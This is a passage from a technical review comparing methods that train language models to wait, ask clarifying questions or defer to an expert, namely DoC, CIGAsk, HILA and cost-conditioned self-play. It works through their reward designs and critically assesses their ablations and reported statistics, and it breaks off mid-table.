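In *DoC*, Ge, Cortez and Alemzadeh (2026) trained a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, to follow medical conversations and suggest a diagnosis. The conversations involve either ambulance crews or doctors taking a medical history. After every two utterances, the model either names a diagnosis from a fixed list or outputs "defer", which here means waiting to hear more, not handing the decision to a person. The model can't ask questions. It keeps making predictions after its first diagnosis, so it can correct a mistake or abandon a right answer.

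The training conversations include a final diagnosis but don't record when that diagnosis first became reasonable. Using the final diagnosis as the label throughout would teach the model to guess from the opening words, so Ge and colleagues use a second model, the labeller, to estimate that moment. They train the labeller on complete conversations, then sample eight diagnoses from it at each point in every conversation. They place the boundary between waiting and diagnosing at the earliest point where at least six of the eight diagnoses are right, provided the same holds at every later point.

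Suppose the number of correct diagnoses at successive points is 2, 7, 4, 6, 7 and 8. The boundary is the fourth point, because the 7 at the second point didn't last. The boundary also can't fall in the opening of the conversation, when the crew is still learning the main complaint and a correct diagnosis may be luck.

Ge and colleagues then retrain the labeller on partial conversations that end at or after the boundary. This helps it recognise the diagnosis sooner, so they estimate the boundaries again. They repeat the process as long as the labeller's accuracy on separate conversations doesn't fall and the average boundary moves earlier by more than 0.5 per cent of the conversation's length. With the ambulance conversations, three rounds moved the average boundary from 27 to 22.5 per cent of the way through.

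These boundaries determine the SFT labels, which are "defer" before the boundary and the true diagnosis from there on. As in R-Tuning, the labels depend on what a model gets right, but here they can change during a conversation.

SFT treats each point separately, and it discourages a right diagnosis just before the boundary even though that would be useful to the crew. RL then scores whole conversations. The model produces eight complete sequences of decisions for each conversation, and each sequence earns the sum of three rewards:

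- **Timing.** A first diagnosis in the opening loses 1 point, right or wrong. After the opening, a right first diagnosis loses an amount that grows steadily to 1 at the boundary and 2 at the end of the conversation. A wrong one loses nothing here, so that an early wrong guess has no advantage over a late one. Never giving a diagnosis usually loses 2.
- **Accuracy.** A right first diagnosis earns 1, a wrong one loses 4.5, and never giving one loses 1.5.
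- **Stability.** From the first diagnosis onwards, each right prediction counts as +1 and each wrong one, or return to waiting, counts as −1. The reward is the average.

In a conversation with 50 decision points, where the opening ends at point 5 and the boundary is point 15, the rewards work out like this:

| What the model does | Timing | Accuracy | Stability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right from point 10 onwards | −0.5 | +1 | +1 | +1.5 |
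| Right from point 15 onwards | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Right, but only at point 50 | −2 | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Never gives a diagnosis | −2 | −1.5 | 0 | −3.5 |
| Wrong at point 10, right from point 20 | 0 | −4.5 | +0.5 | −4.0 |
| Wrong from point 10 onwards | 0 | −4.5 | −1 | −5.5 |

The best time to commit depends on what the model would learn by waiting. If the rest of the conversation would settle the matter by point 20, the model should commit at point 10 only if it is more than 88 per cent sure. If it would learn nothing more, it should commit at point 10 whenever its chance of being right is above 29 per cent, because never committing carries a 3.5-point penalty. A medical service might well prefer silence to a suggestion that is probably wrong, so it would need a smaller penalty for never committing.

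The RL stage uses a form of GRPO that divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which can shrink some of the intended difference between large and small penalties. It gives every decision in a conversation the same advantage, and its KL term measures drift from the fine-tuned model. Running SFT first clearly helped. RL alone got the first diagnosis right in 42 per cent of the ambulance test conversations, compared with 75 per cent when it followed SFT.

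### SFT first, then RL: learning to ask

*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) used the same order of training for a model that can reason, ask a question or answer. Its method, CIGAsk, is named after "counterfactual information gain", the reward it gives for useful questions. In one example, a user asks for a company's "operating loss carryforward", a tax figure, but the table in front of the model lists one amount for 2018 and another for 2019.

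The warm start uses about 1,300 example dialogues with several turns. During RL, the model makes five attempts at each request and can ask up to three questions per attempt. GPT-4o plays the user. It knows which year the user means, but its prompt tells it not to reveal any figures and to push back if a question is vague. The reward for an attempt is

reward = answer score + 0.3 × information gain of each question + ambiguity bonus

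The answer score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how many words the answer shares with the correct one. The information gain comes from a frozen reference model, which training doesn't change:

information gain = log P(right answer, given the user's reply) − log P(right answer, without the reply)

Suppose the reference model gives the right amount a 40 per cent probability before it sees the user's reply. If the agent asks which year the user means, the reply might raise this to 80 per cent. The gain is log 2, or 0.69, which adds 0.21 to the reward. If the agent asks only for "more context" and the user repeats the request, the probability stays at about 40 per cent and the question adds almost nothing to the reward. Li and colleagues limit the gain to between −0.5 and 2 so that a single question can't dominate training. They freeze the reference model because the agent's probabilities change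 during training, so using those instead would give the same question different rewards at different times.

The ambiguity bonus teaches the model when to ask. It requires a label showing whether each training request is ambiguous:

| Request | Asks at least once | Never asks |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear | −0.3 | 0 |

If a request has a chance a of being ambiguous, asking earns an average bonus of 0.3a − 0.3(1 − a), while not asking earns −0.3a, so asking is better when a is above one third. Changing the 0.3 scales both sides equally, so it changes the bonus's weight relative to the other rewards but not this threshold. Useful questions also improve the answer and are rewarded for information gain, so asking maximises the full reward at somewhat lower probabilities too. The reward includes no general penalty for taking the user's time, so a second or third question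 about an ambiguous request reduces the reward only if it lowers the probability of the right answer.

Basic GRPO uses one advantage for a whole attempt, but CIGAsk calculates two. One comes from the answer score and the ambiguity bonus, and applies to every part of the attempt. The other comes from comparing the information gain of the questions in the group, and applies only to the questions. Suppose the agent asks the right question but then misreads the table. The poor answer might give the whole attempt an advantage of −1, while the question gets a separate +1.5. Training then makes the question more likely, with a net advantage of +0.5, and the rest of the attempt less likely.

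Li and colleagues note that information gain provides no signal when an attempt contains no questions, which is one reason they add the ambiguity bonus. But even with the bonus, some sampled attempts must contain questions. If all five attempts at an ambiguous request contain none, each receives the same 0.3 penalty, which GRPO cancels by subtracting the average. If only one attempt contains a question, that question gets an advantage from the bonus but none from its information gain, because there is no other question to compare it with.

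When Li and colleagues tested the model after the warm start but before RL, it asked no questions. It may still have asked some during RL, which sampled responses at random, whereas the tests mostly used the model's most probable response. Before fine-tuning, the original model had asked fairly often when its prompt offered the choice, though more often about clear requests than ambiguous ones. The warm start may therefore have done more to improve the model's answers than to get it to ask questions.

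### Both at once: learning from the expert's answer

In CIGAsk and DoC, SFT ends before RL begins. Yang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Collaboration with Humans*, combine the two in a single loss, so that an agent learns both when to defer and how to solve the problems it deferred. Their system, HILA (Human-In-the-Loop Multi-Agent Collaboration), normally has three agents work on the same problem for three rounds. In each round, an agent sees its own latest solution and those of its peers, then chooses one of three actions:

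- endorse a peer's solution;
- write a new solution;
- defer to an expert, whose solution becomes the agent's output for that round.

The reward is 1 for a correct output and 0 for an incorrect one, minus a penalty that depends on the action. Endorsing has no penalty, writing a new solution has a penalty of C_create, and deferring has a larger penalty, C_defer. Yang and colleagues tried values from 0.05 to 0.2 for C_create and from 0.1 to 0.5 for C_defer.

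The advantage of each action is its reward minus the average reward of all the available actions. With penalties of 0.1 and 0.3, and one peer solution to endorse, the advantages are as follows:

| Which outputs are right | Endorse | Write | Defer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | +0.13 | +0.03 | −0.17 |
| The new solution and the expert's | −0.53 | +0.37 | +0.17 |
| Only the expert's | −0.20 | −0.30 | +0.50 |

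A deferral that saves the agent from an error therefore has three times the effect of an unnecessary one. Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, would make the two effects almost equal in size, at +1.40 and −1.34, but the printed formula omits this step. However, the listed experimental settings include advantage normalisation, so the actual runs may have included the division.

Yang and colleagues build the training data in advance by trying every available action in each situation. Every group therefore includes a deferral, even if the model would almost never choose one, so they don't need a warm start to make deferrals appear. This is practical because there are only a few kinds of action and a wrong solution to a mathematics problem does no harm. A booking agent would need a simulator to try every action safely.

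The joint loss adds SFT only when the agent defers:

total loss = RL loss + λ × (1 if the agent deferred, otherwise 0) × SFT loss

The RL loss includes a KL penalty and a bonus for keeping several actions probable. The SFT loss, weighted by λ, trains the agent to reproduce the expert's worked solution. The training data contained about 8,000 groups of actions for RL and 2,000 expert solutions for SFT.

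DoC uses SFT to teach the model when to wait, whereas HILA uses it to teach the agent to solve the problem, so that it has less need to defer next time. On school mathematics, deferrals fell from 29 per cent of decisions before training to 17 per cent after it.

But the agent learns from the expert's solutions only on problems where it defers. If it is confident and wrong, it keeps its own solution and never receives the expert's. RL still discourages the decision not to defer, because the training data include what the expert would have achieved, but it doesn't show the agent how to solve the problem.

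### The rule that HILA's reward implies

Let p be the chance that the best peer solution is right, q the chance that a new solution would be right and e the chance that the expert is right. Endorsing earns p on average, writing earns q − C_create and deferring earns e − C_defer. To maximise the average reward, the agent should defer when

the larger of p and q − C_create is below e − C_defer

The agent should defer when its expected accuracy alone, minus the small penalty if it writes a new solution, is below the expert's accuracy minus the penalty for deferring. If the expert is right 90 per cent of the time and the penalties are again 0.1 for writing a new solution and 0.3 for deferring, the agent should defer when the best peer solution has less than a 60 per cent chance of being right and a new one has less than a 70 per cent chance.

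This is the rule derived earlier for a fallible expert, with C_defer in place of the deferral cost divided by the error cost. A penalty of 0.1 corresponds to errors that are ten times as bad as a deferral (R = 10), and a penalty of 0.5 to errors that are twice as bad (R = 2). The rule covers only the current round, so it leaves out the benefit to the other agents, who see the expert's solution in the next round and can endorse it without incurring the penalty.

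HILA uses the same penalty for deferring on every task, whatever the stakes. Yang and colleagues choose it by checking how well the system balances accuracy against cost on problems kept out of training. A single penalty makes sense when every problem is a test question worth one point, but it suits an agent with tools less well. In the earlier example, the agent should never defer before opening a file but should be at least 95 per cent sure before sending an email. With a perfect expert and a penalty of 0.3, HILA's rule would make it defer in both cases whenever it was less than 70 per cent sure.

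### Alternating: fine-tuning on the best choice at each cost

Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, put the costs in the prompt and trained one model to respond to them. Their assistant receives questions that may be ambiguous. It can guess what the user means, list answers for several meanings, or ask the user and then do either. The reward is

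reward = answer score − α × number of questions − β × number of words in the final answer

The answer score runs from 0 to 100. The prompt includes two penalties, α for each question and β for each word. A voice assistant in a car might have a high β, because long answers are tiresome to listen to, while a user in a hurry might set a high α.

In an example from the assistant's prompt, a user asks when the first Harry Potter came out, without saying whether they mean the book or the film. A one-word guess has a 50 per cent chance of being right. Asking first makes a one-word answer certain to be right, and so does a 15-word answer that gives both dates. The best choice depends on the costs:

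| Cost of a question (α) | Cost per word (β) | Guess | Ask, then answer | Give both dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 49.9 | 89.9 | **98.5** |
| 10 | 1 | 49 | **89** | 85 |
| 60 | 5 | **45** | 35 | 25 |

If the penalty per word is ten times larger, the 14 extra words lose more points than a question does, so asking becomes the best choice. Guessing is better than asking when the penalty for a question exceeds the 50 points it is expected to gain.

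Berant and colleagues trained the assistant with a version of Reinforced Self-Training (ReST), which alternates between sampling and fine-tuning. They used Gemma 2 9B, a Google model, as both the assistant and the simulated user. Each round works as follows:

1. For each question and each thing the user might mean, the two models hold 192 conversations. Each conversation has a randomly chosen α of 0, 2 or 20 and β of 0.1, 0.7 or 5.
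2. The program discards conversations in which the answer scored very low or the simulated user ignored what the assistant said.
3. For each question and pair of costs, it calculates the average reward of each sequence of actions, such as asking and then answering. It averages over all the things the user might mean and selects the best sequence.
4. For each possible meaning, it takes the highest-scoring conversation that followed that sequence. The assistant then learns from these conversations by ordinary SFT.
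5. The improved assistant holds the conversations for the next round. There are three rounds in all.

Averaging scores across conversations prevents the assistant from learning to rely on lucky guesses. If it guesses that the user means the book, it earns almost full marks in some conversations but fails whenever the user means the film. Selecting the highest-scoring conversation without averaging would often teach the assistant to guess.

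The discarding step could weaken this protection. It removes many wrong guesses before the program calculates the averages, which may make guessing look safer than it is. In the first round, it removed 66 per cent of conversations on one of the two datasets because of low scores. This would be a more serious problem when training an agent to defer, because the tasks it keeps failing are the ones it most needs to hand over.

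In this method, the reward is used only to select examples, and the model trains on them with the same loss as in SFT. A larger penalty can therefore change which conversation is selected, whereas GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards can cancel its effect. Each selected conversation also has about the same weight in training, however large the penalties it avoided. This may reduce the risk that large penalties on hard questions teach the assistant to refuse easy ones too, but the experiments don't test this because the assistant had no option to abstain.

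### Does one model learn to follow the costs?

Berant and colleagues tested the assistant on AmbigQA, general-knowledge questions that it answers from memory, and PACIFIC, questions about financial documents. These are the results for ambiguous questions, averaged over the nine pairs of costs. The last row for each dataset picks the best sequence for each question with hindsight:

| Dataset | Method | Reward | Answer score | Asked a question |
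|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA | Prompt only | −34.5 | 16.2 | 67% |
| | Prompt with reasoning | −20.1 | 16.4 | 54% |
| | Always answer directly | 1.3 | 14.3 | 0% |
| | Trained on costs | 6.6 | 19.9 | 40% |
| | Best in hindsight | 15.8 | 23.1 | 36% |
| PACIFIC | Prompt only | 11.5 | 55.3 | 18% |
| | Prompt with reasoning | 33.0 | 50.0 | 16% |
| | Always answer directly | 42.4 | 52.3 | 0% |
| | Trained on costs | 54.3 | 65.7 | 43% |
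| | Best in hindsight | 65.2 | 73.9 | 43% |

The trained assistant earned the highest reward of the methods usable in practice. It also asked for clarification less often when a question was clear, doing so 26 per cent of the time on AmbigQA and 21 per cent on PACIFIC.

The comparison with prompting overstates the improvement, because the prompted assistant scored lower than one that never asked anything. Some of the remaining gain on AmbigQA came from better answers. An assistant fine-tuned only on good direct answers scored 3.6 on ambiguous questions, about halfway between the untrained assistant's direct answers and the full method. On clear questions it scored 31.0, close to the full method's 31.4. PACIFIC provides stronger evidence that choosing well when to ask helps, since the trained assistant scored 8.8 points more than one that always asked before answering.

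The following figures for AmbigQA show whether the models responded to the costs. The first three columns give the share of conversations with a question to the user, and the last three give the share in which the model listed several answers:

| Model | α = 0 | α = 2 | α = 20 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.7 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompt only | 24% | 34% | 50% | 24% | 22% | 25% |
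| Gemini 3 Flash, prompt only | 34% | 30% | 22% | 67% | 65% | 58% |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained on costs | 55% | 43% | 18% | 29% | 15% | 9% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash responded with a question twice as often when questions carried a high penalty as when they carried none. Gemini 3 Flash adjusted its behavior in the right direction but still listed several answers in most conversations when each word carried a 5-point penalty. Both models have more knowledge than Gemma and gave better answers, yet they earned less reward on ambiguous questions. Newer models may adjust better to stated penalties without training.

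Berant and colleagues also tested the trained model on values of α and β it had not seen in training. On both datasets, it asked less often as the cost of asking rose, and listed answers less often as the cost of listing them rose. Both rates fell smoothly and stayed between those for the neighbouring trained values. This is better evidence that a model can learn a general response to a number in the prompt than DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's test, which reused the training ratios. However, it shows only that the overall rates changed sensibly, not that the model made the best choice for each question.

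On individual questions, the model was much less reliable. When raising α from 0 to 20 changed whether it was best to ask, the model made the right change in 45 per cent of cases on AmbigQA and 62 per cent on PACIFIC. When β was raised from 0.1 to 5, the model started or stopped listing answers in only 9 and 14 per cent of the cases where it should have. Berant and colleagues suggest that the original model produced better examples of clarifying questions than of lists. A user who raises the penalty on questions will therefore get fewer of them, but the model won't always drop the least useful ones.

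### Which parts of the self-training matter?

Berant and colleagues removed two parts of the method and trained for one round. In one version, the program picked the highest-scoring conversation without comparing average rewards. In the other, the assistant learned which action to take but not the wording of its questions and answers. The table gives results for ambiguous questions:

| Version | AmbigQA reward | AmbigQA answer score | PACIFIC reward | PACIFIC answer score |
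|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method, one round | 2.0 | 17.3 | 45.8 | 62.4 |
| No averaging | −11.5 | 18.4 | 44.8 | 61.2 |
| Actions only | 4.5 | 6.8 | 33.1 | 50.8 |

Averaging made a large difference on AmbigQA but hardly any on PACIFIC. One possible reason is that the assistant answers AmbigQA questions from memory, which makes lucky guesses more common, while on PACIFIC it can look up the figures.

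Training the assistant only to choose actions reduced its answer score on both datasets. On ambiguous AmbigQA questions, its reward rose slightly because it incurred much smaller penalties for questions and words, but its answers were far worse. On clear AmbigQA questions, its reward fell from 26.3 to 7.8. Much of the method's benefit therefore comes from learning to ask and answer better, as well as from learning when to ask. In one PACIFIC conversation, the prompted assistant asked what the user meant by "less than 100 million", while the trained one asked which of two table rows with the same name the user meant.

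The method also worked with smaller models on PACIFIC. Gemma 2 2B's reward on ambiguous questions rose from 26.3 with a prompt alone to 43.3 after one round. Qwen 3 4B's rose from −265.9 to 3.8, but the model still asked questions in only 6 per cent of conversations when asking carried no penalty, so it must have gained mainly by writing less.

### What each method needs from experts and simulators

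| Method | Labels for each training case | Who responds during training |
|---|---|---|
| DoC | Final diagnosis and the topic of each utterance | Nobody |
| CIGAsk | Right answer, what the user meant, and whether the request is ambiguous | GPT-4o as the user |
| HILA | Right answer | A stronger language model as the expert |
| Cost-conditioned self-training | Every plausible meaning, with its right answer | A copy of the original model as the user |

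DoC can learn from recordings because the conversation continues the same way whatever the model decides. This wouldn't work for a booking agent, because a recording of a successful rebooking can't show what would have happened if the agent had cancelled the flight first.

Methods that teach a model to ask questions need a user who knows what the request meant and can reply. A model that simulates this user doesn't have to be very capable. Berant and colleagues got similar results when they replaced their simulated user with a 4-billion-parameter model, and Li and colleagues lost little performance by replacing GPT-4o with a 7-billion-parameter one. But if good questions get bad replies, the model being trained learns that asking doesn't help. With a 3-billion-parameter simulator whose replies fitted the user's meaning in only one of eight cases checked, CIGAsk's model asked for clarification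 on 46 per cent of ambiguous requests instead of 87 per cent.

HILA requires the most work from its expert because its training data include the result of every available action. The expert therefore has to solve every training problem, including those the agent could have solved alone. Each stored solution can be reused in several situations that arise from the same problem, but the expert's workload still grows with the number of problems rather than with the number of times the agent needs help.

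## What do ablations show about each component?

HILA, DoC and CIGAsk each combine examples to imitate with one or more rewards, and HILA also has a stronger model to consult. When such a system does well, any of these parts could be responsible. Researchers try to find out which by ablation, that is, by training or running the system again with one part removed or replaced.

### What a clean test needs

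Separating the effects of SFT and RL requires four versions of a model: one with neither, one with SFT alone, one with RL alone and one with both. *Illusion of Alignment* (2026), which trains a model to ask questions that bring out hidden disagreements in a discussion, comes close to this design. The baseline scored 28.0 out of 100, RL alone barely more, SFT alone 38.1 and the combination 51.8. RL therefore added 13.7 points after SFT but almost nothing without it. Without the RL-only result, a reader might conclude that RL adds 13.7 points with or without SFT.

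The versions should also train on the same data for about as long. Otherwise a model with both stages may beat one with SFT alone just because it trained more. *CEDAR-GRPO* (2026) meets most of these conditions in a study of reasoning about likely explanations. Its SFT and RL versions used the same base model, pool of tasks and answer format. RL did better on every held-out task with one base model and on 9 of 11 with another. Those tasks didn't involve deferral, so the results don't show whether RL improves it, but the same design could be used to test that.

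Two training runs with identical settings can produce different models, because training involves random choices. Several runs show how large this variation is.

Accuracy also means little without the deferral rate, since a system can become more accurate simply by consulting its expert more often. The best check is a control that defers equally often but at random. If the agent is right with probability a and the expert with probability e, handing over a random share d of cases gives an expected accuracy of

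a + d(e − a)

Suppose the agent is right 60 per cent of the time, the expert is right 90 per cent of the time, and the agent defers on 30 per cent of cases. Random deferral would score 69 per cent. If the agent deferred only on cases it would have got wrong, the system would score 87 per cent. A system that scores 70 per cent does 10 points better than the agent alone, but only one of those points comes from choosing which cases to defer.

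None of the three systems meets the whole standard:

| Requirement | HILA | DoC | CIGAsk |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four versions | No SFT alone | Yes | No RL alone |
| Equal data and training | No | Same conversations, more training | No |
| Repeated runs | Three for most results | Three for the main comparison, one for ablations | One |
| Rate of deferring or asking | Reported | Reported as the time of the first diagnosis | Reported |
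| Random control at an equal rate | No | No, but a comparison with fixed waiting times | No |

### What training added to HILA

Yang and colleagues tested HILA untrained, with RL alone, and with RL and SFT together. The agents ran on Llama 3.1 8B, with GPT-4o-mini as the expert. The tests were GSM8K (school mathematics), AMC (competition mathematics) and MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects). The table gives the share of problems the system got right and, in brackets, the share of the agents' decisions that were deferrals:

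| Version | GSM8K | AMC | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 88.15% (29%) | 33.33% (24%) | 68.30% (19%) |
| RL alone | 88.38% (26%) | 32.50% (20%) | 70.47% (15%) |
| RL and SFT | 89.86% (17%) | 35.83% (12%) | 73.62% (5%) |

Some of these differences could be due to chance in which test questions were chosen. A score p on n questions has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), so the difference between two versions has a 95 per cent margin of error of about 2.4 points on GSM8K (1,319 test problems) and 5.3 points on MMLU, from which Yang and colleagues took 570 questions. On AMC the margin is at least 12 points, because HILA's scores are consistent with a total of only 120 answers.

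No single step in the table exceeds its margin. The total gain from training is 1.7 points on GSM8K, 2.5 on AMC and 5.3 on MMLU, and only the MMLU gain reaches its margin, barely. Averaging three runs doesn't help much, because it reduces the variation from the model's randomness but doesn't add test questions.

These margins are somewhat too wide because they treat the two versions as if they had answered different questions. Comparing their results question by question would be more sensitive. On MMLU, for example, adding SFT to RL gained about 18 questions. That gain would be statistically significant if the two versions' results differed on fewer than about 80 of the 570 questions, but Yang and colleagues report only averages, not results for each question.

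With RL alone, the agents deferred 3 or 4 percentage points less often on every test, and their accuracy didn't detectably change. A penalty for deferring should reduce deferrals. Yang and colleagues also found that raising the penalty from 0.1 to 0.5 made the agents defer less on AMC, mostly endorsing a peer's solution instead, and that too high a penalty could lower accuracy.

They conclude that RL mainly improves the system's choice of when to defer. But agents would also defer less if RL made them more reluctant to defer on every problem, easy or hard. The accuracy results can't distinguish these explanations. Even if the expert were 30 points more accurate than the agents, cancelling 3 deferrals in every 100 decisions at random would lower accuracy by only about 0.9 points by the formula above, and the test is too small to detect that.

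The deferral rate also understates how much the expert contributes. Each problem involves up to nine decisions, so a deferral rate of 17 per cent would bring the expert into up to 81 per cent of problems if deferrals were independent. The true share is likely to be lower because deferrals probably cluster on hard problems, but it can't be calculated from the published rates, and an organisation paying for an expert's time would need to know it.

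### Where HILA's lead comes from

HILA achieved most of its improvement over a single Llama model before any training. On GSM8K, where the single model got 72.76 per cent right, the untrained system already had 90 per cent of the final gain. On MMLU, where the single model got 57.99 per cent right, it had 66 per cent of the gain. The untrained system could already consult GPT-4o-mini, and giving it a stronger expert raised its scores to about the level reached by training.

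The comparison methods had no expert. They included several ways for agents to debate or divide up a problem. On GSM8K, the best of them scored 84.89 per cent, so untrained HILA was already 3.3 points ahead and training added another 1.7. On MMLU, however, the best comparison method scored 69.89 per cent, slightly more than untrained HILA, so the final lead of 3.7 points depended on training.

Even HILA's lead on GSM8K depends on which methods it is compared with. *Maestro* (2025), an earlier multi-agent system with the same first author, Wei Yang, scored 89.33 per cent with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and no outside expert. Yang and colleagues cite Maestro in the HILA paper but leave it out of their comparison. Both papers report the same score for a standard debate method, 83.52 per cent, so they probably tested in the same way. Including Maestro reduces HILA's lead from 5 points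 to half a point.

The AMC comparison is also unreliable because the numbers in HILA's main results table are inconsistent. The table lists a gain of 24.47 points over the single model, but the scores, 35.83 and 8.03, differ by 27.80. The listed figure matches the gain from RL alone (32.50 − 8.03), so it was probably left over from an earlier draft.

The two scores also seem to come from different sets of problems. The comparison methods' scores all fit a total of 249 problems, but HILA's 35.83 per cent does not. It matches 43 correct answers out of 120. In a later table, where the scores again fit a total of 120, the single Llama model scores 16.67 per cent instead of 8.03. That table probably uses the same problems as HILA's score, which would make HILA's gain about 19 points. GPT-4o-mini alone scores 39.17 per cent there, so always deferring to it might have worked at least as well as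 the trained policy.

### Did HILA learn to defer or to solve problems?

Yang and colleagues put the trained Llama model into methods that never defer:

| Method | GSM8K, original → trained | AMC | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 72.76% → 82.11% | 8.03% → 10.84% | 57.99% → 61.58% |
| Debate | 83.52% → 88.93% | 19.28% → 21.69% | 67.59% → 69.57% |
| DyLAN (changes which agents communicate) | 82.03% → 88.32% | 19.68% → 25.30% | 66.85% → 68.72% |

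The single model gained 9.4 points on GSM8K, about three times the margin of error. Its AMC and MMLU scores all rose too, though each gain is too small to be sure of on its own. Training clearly made the model better at school mathematics, whether or not it could ask for help.

This looks like distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a stronger one's outputs, here the expert's worked solutions. The results would also fit an effect of extra practice. The gain was largest on GSM8K, the only test for which Yang and colleagues trained on the benchmark's own training problems rather than imitations written by GPT-5.

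Without deferral, debate with the trained model scores 88.93 per cent on GSM8K, less than a point below the complete system. So on this test, being able to consult an expert adds little once the model has learned from one. On MMLU, the complete system scores 4 points higher than the same debate, so deferral may still help there.

Neither the main results nor the appendix includes a version with SFT alone. The drop in deferrals from 26 to 17 per cent on GSM8K, and the accompanying gain in accuracy, could therefore have come from training on the expert's solutions, without any contribution from RL. Training on expert solutions to randomly chosen problems would also test whether the agent learns more from the problems it chose to defer than from others.

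An earlier system was tested with SFT alone. In *Learning to Deliberate* (2025), Wei Yang and Jesse Thomason trained agents to keep their own solution, revise it or accept a peer's, with no expert available. Averaged over six benchmarks, SFT alone scored 52.1 per cent, hardly more than an untrained debate method at 52.0. Adding GRPO to SFT raised the score to 54.4, and adding instead a method that uses only the ranking of the rewards raised it to 55.4. Adding PPO lowered it to 50.9, so RL after SFT can evidently help or hurt, depending on the algorithm.

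### DoC: better timing, similar accuracy

DoC, the diagnosis system, comes closest to the four-version design. Ge and colleagues ran the main comparison three times and also trained the same small model with R-Tuning. To score each decision to wait or commit, they forced the model to name a diagnosis. They counted waiting as correct if that diagnosis was wrong, and committing as correct if it was right.

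| Measure | Prompt only | R-Tuning | DoC, SFT alone | DoC, SFT and RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ambulance crews** | | | | |
| First diagnosis right | 10.6% | 70.0% | 74.4% | 76.7% |
| Correct decisions to wait or commit | 50.3% | 76.8% | 73.7% | 79.3% |
| Errors from the first diagnosis onwards | 86.6% | 25.1% | 22.5% | 16.4% |
| **Medical histories** | | | | |
| First diagnosis right | 15.9% | 47.8% | 50.2% | 51.2% |
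| Correct decisions to wait or commit | 43.8% | 58.1% | 56.0% | 61.8% |
| Errors from the first diagnosis onwards | 88.0% | 64.8% | 51.2% | 48.3% |

SFT accounts for nearly all of the improvement in the first diagnosis. RL added 1 point with medical histories and 2.3 points with ambulance crews, which is little more than one of the 60 test conversations.

RL had a clearer effect on the decision to wait. It raised the share of correct decisions by 5.6 and 5.8 points, each about three times the standard error across the runs. This is better evidence than HILA's that RL improves the choice itself. But R-Tuning also made better waiting decisions than DoC's own SFT stage, so RL's advantage over the best SFT recipe was only 2.5 and 3.7 points. The tests also used just 60 and 69 conversations, a limitation that repeated runs can't correct.

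Ge and colleagues ran the remaining ablations once, on the ambulance conversations. RL alone usually got its first diagnosis wrong, but it guessed early and often, and it reached a correct diagnosis earlier than any other version, with 74 per cent of the conversation remaining. SFT alone got the first diagnosis right as often as the full method in this run. Adding RL to SFT moved the first correct diagnosis earlier, from 61.7 to 64.5 per cent of the conversation remaining.

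Removing the timing reward cut that figure to 57.4 per cent, below SFT alone. Removing the stability reward raised errors from the first diagnosis onwards to 24.2 per cent, compared with 18.7 for the full method and 22.2 for SFT alone. Accuracy at the first diagnosis hardly changed in either case. RL seems to have improved the qualities its reward measured while others got worse, though with one run on 60 conversations the declines could be chance.

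Ge and colleagues also replaced the estimated boundary between waiting and diagnosing with a fixed fraction of each conversation, so the model learned to wait without learning which conversations needed more time. With the fraction set at 10 per cent, the model made its first diagnosis 22 per cent of the way through on average, about the same as with estimated boundaries (23 per cent), but it was right 65 per cent of the time instead of 75. This comparison is close to a random control at an equal rate, and it suggests that the estimated boundaries carry information about individual conversations. Re-estimating the boundaries over three rounds mainly made the model diagnose earlier and added only one correct first diagnosis.

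### CIGAsk: which reward teaches asking?

For CIGAsk, Li and colleagues removed the information-gain reward, the ambiguity bonus or both, always keeping the reward for a good answer. The d′ column below applies the measure of discrimination used earlier for AgentAbstain, with questions about ambiguous requests as hits and questions about clear ones as false alarms:

| Version | Answer score | Answer score after asking | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear | d′ |
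|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT alone | 0.581 | – | 0% | 0% | – |
| SFT and RL, answer reward only | 0.683 | 0.657 | 8.7% | 3.5% | 0.45 |
| Plus information gain | 0.736 | 0.733 | 17.1% | 3.6% | 0.85 |
| Plus ambiguity bonus | 0.744 | 0.700 | 76.3% | 16.7% | 1.68 |
| Plus both | 0.795 | 0.768 | 87.3% | 26.0% | 1.78 |

The ordinary answer reward accounted for nearly half of the improvement over SFT. The model trained with that reward alone seldom asked questions, so it must have learned mostly to answer better. The ambiguity bonus did the most to teach the model when to ask. Information gain had less effect on when the model asked, but it improved the answers that followed a question.

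The full version still asks for clarification too often. It questions about 26 per cent of clear requests, and because only about 16 per cent of the test requests are ambiguous, roughly three in five of the requests it questions needed no clarification. This may be specific to Qwen2.5-7B. When Li and colleagues used the same method with Gemma 2 9B, the model questioned about 81 per cent of ambiguous requests and 3 per cent of clear ones.

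With 1,952 test requests, the sampling error in the difference between two answer scores is at most about 0.03. The larger problem is that Li and colleagues trained each version only once. They also tried weights of 0.1 and 0.5 for the ambiguity bonus, instead of the usual 0.3, and got answer scores of 0.702 and 0.703, both lower than the 0.736 they got with no bonus. There is no obvious reason for a medium bonus to help when a smaller one and a larger one both do harm, so scores may vary by several hundredths from run to run. That variation would be as large as the separate effect of either reward on the answer score.

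The bonus's effect on asking is much too large to explain this way. At all three bonus weights, the model asked questions about 68 to 87 per cent of ambiguous requests, compared with 17 per cent without the bonus.

Another ablation supports measuring information gain with a frozen reference model. When the model being trained scored its own questions, the answer score fell to 0.607 and the model asked about only 23 per cent of ambiguous requests. This was worse than leaving out the information-gain reward.

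### Removing the confidence gate

An ablation can also change the deferral rule and leave the trained model alone. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Fast, Anywhere*, describe AnyS1, which pairs a 4-billion-parameter model with a larger one. The small model, which they call System 1, handles choices from a list, such as which cupboard to search next. A confidence gate passes the choice to the larger model, System 2, when the small model's highest probability is below a threshold. The larger model also does all the open-ended writing. These are the results with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as the larger model:

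| Test | Larger model makes every choice | Small model with gate | Small model without gate |
|---|---|---|---|
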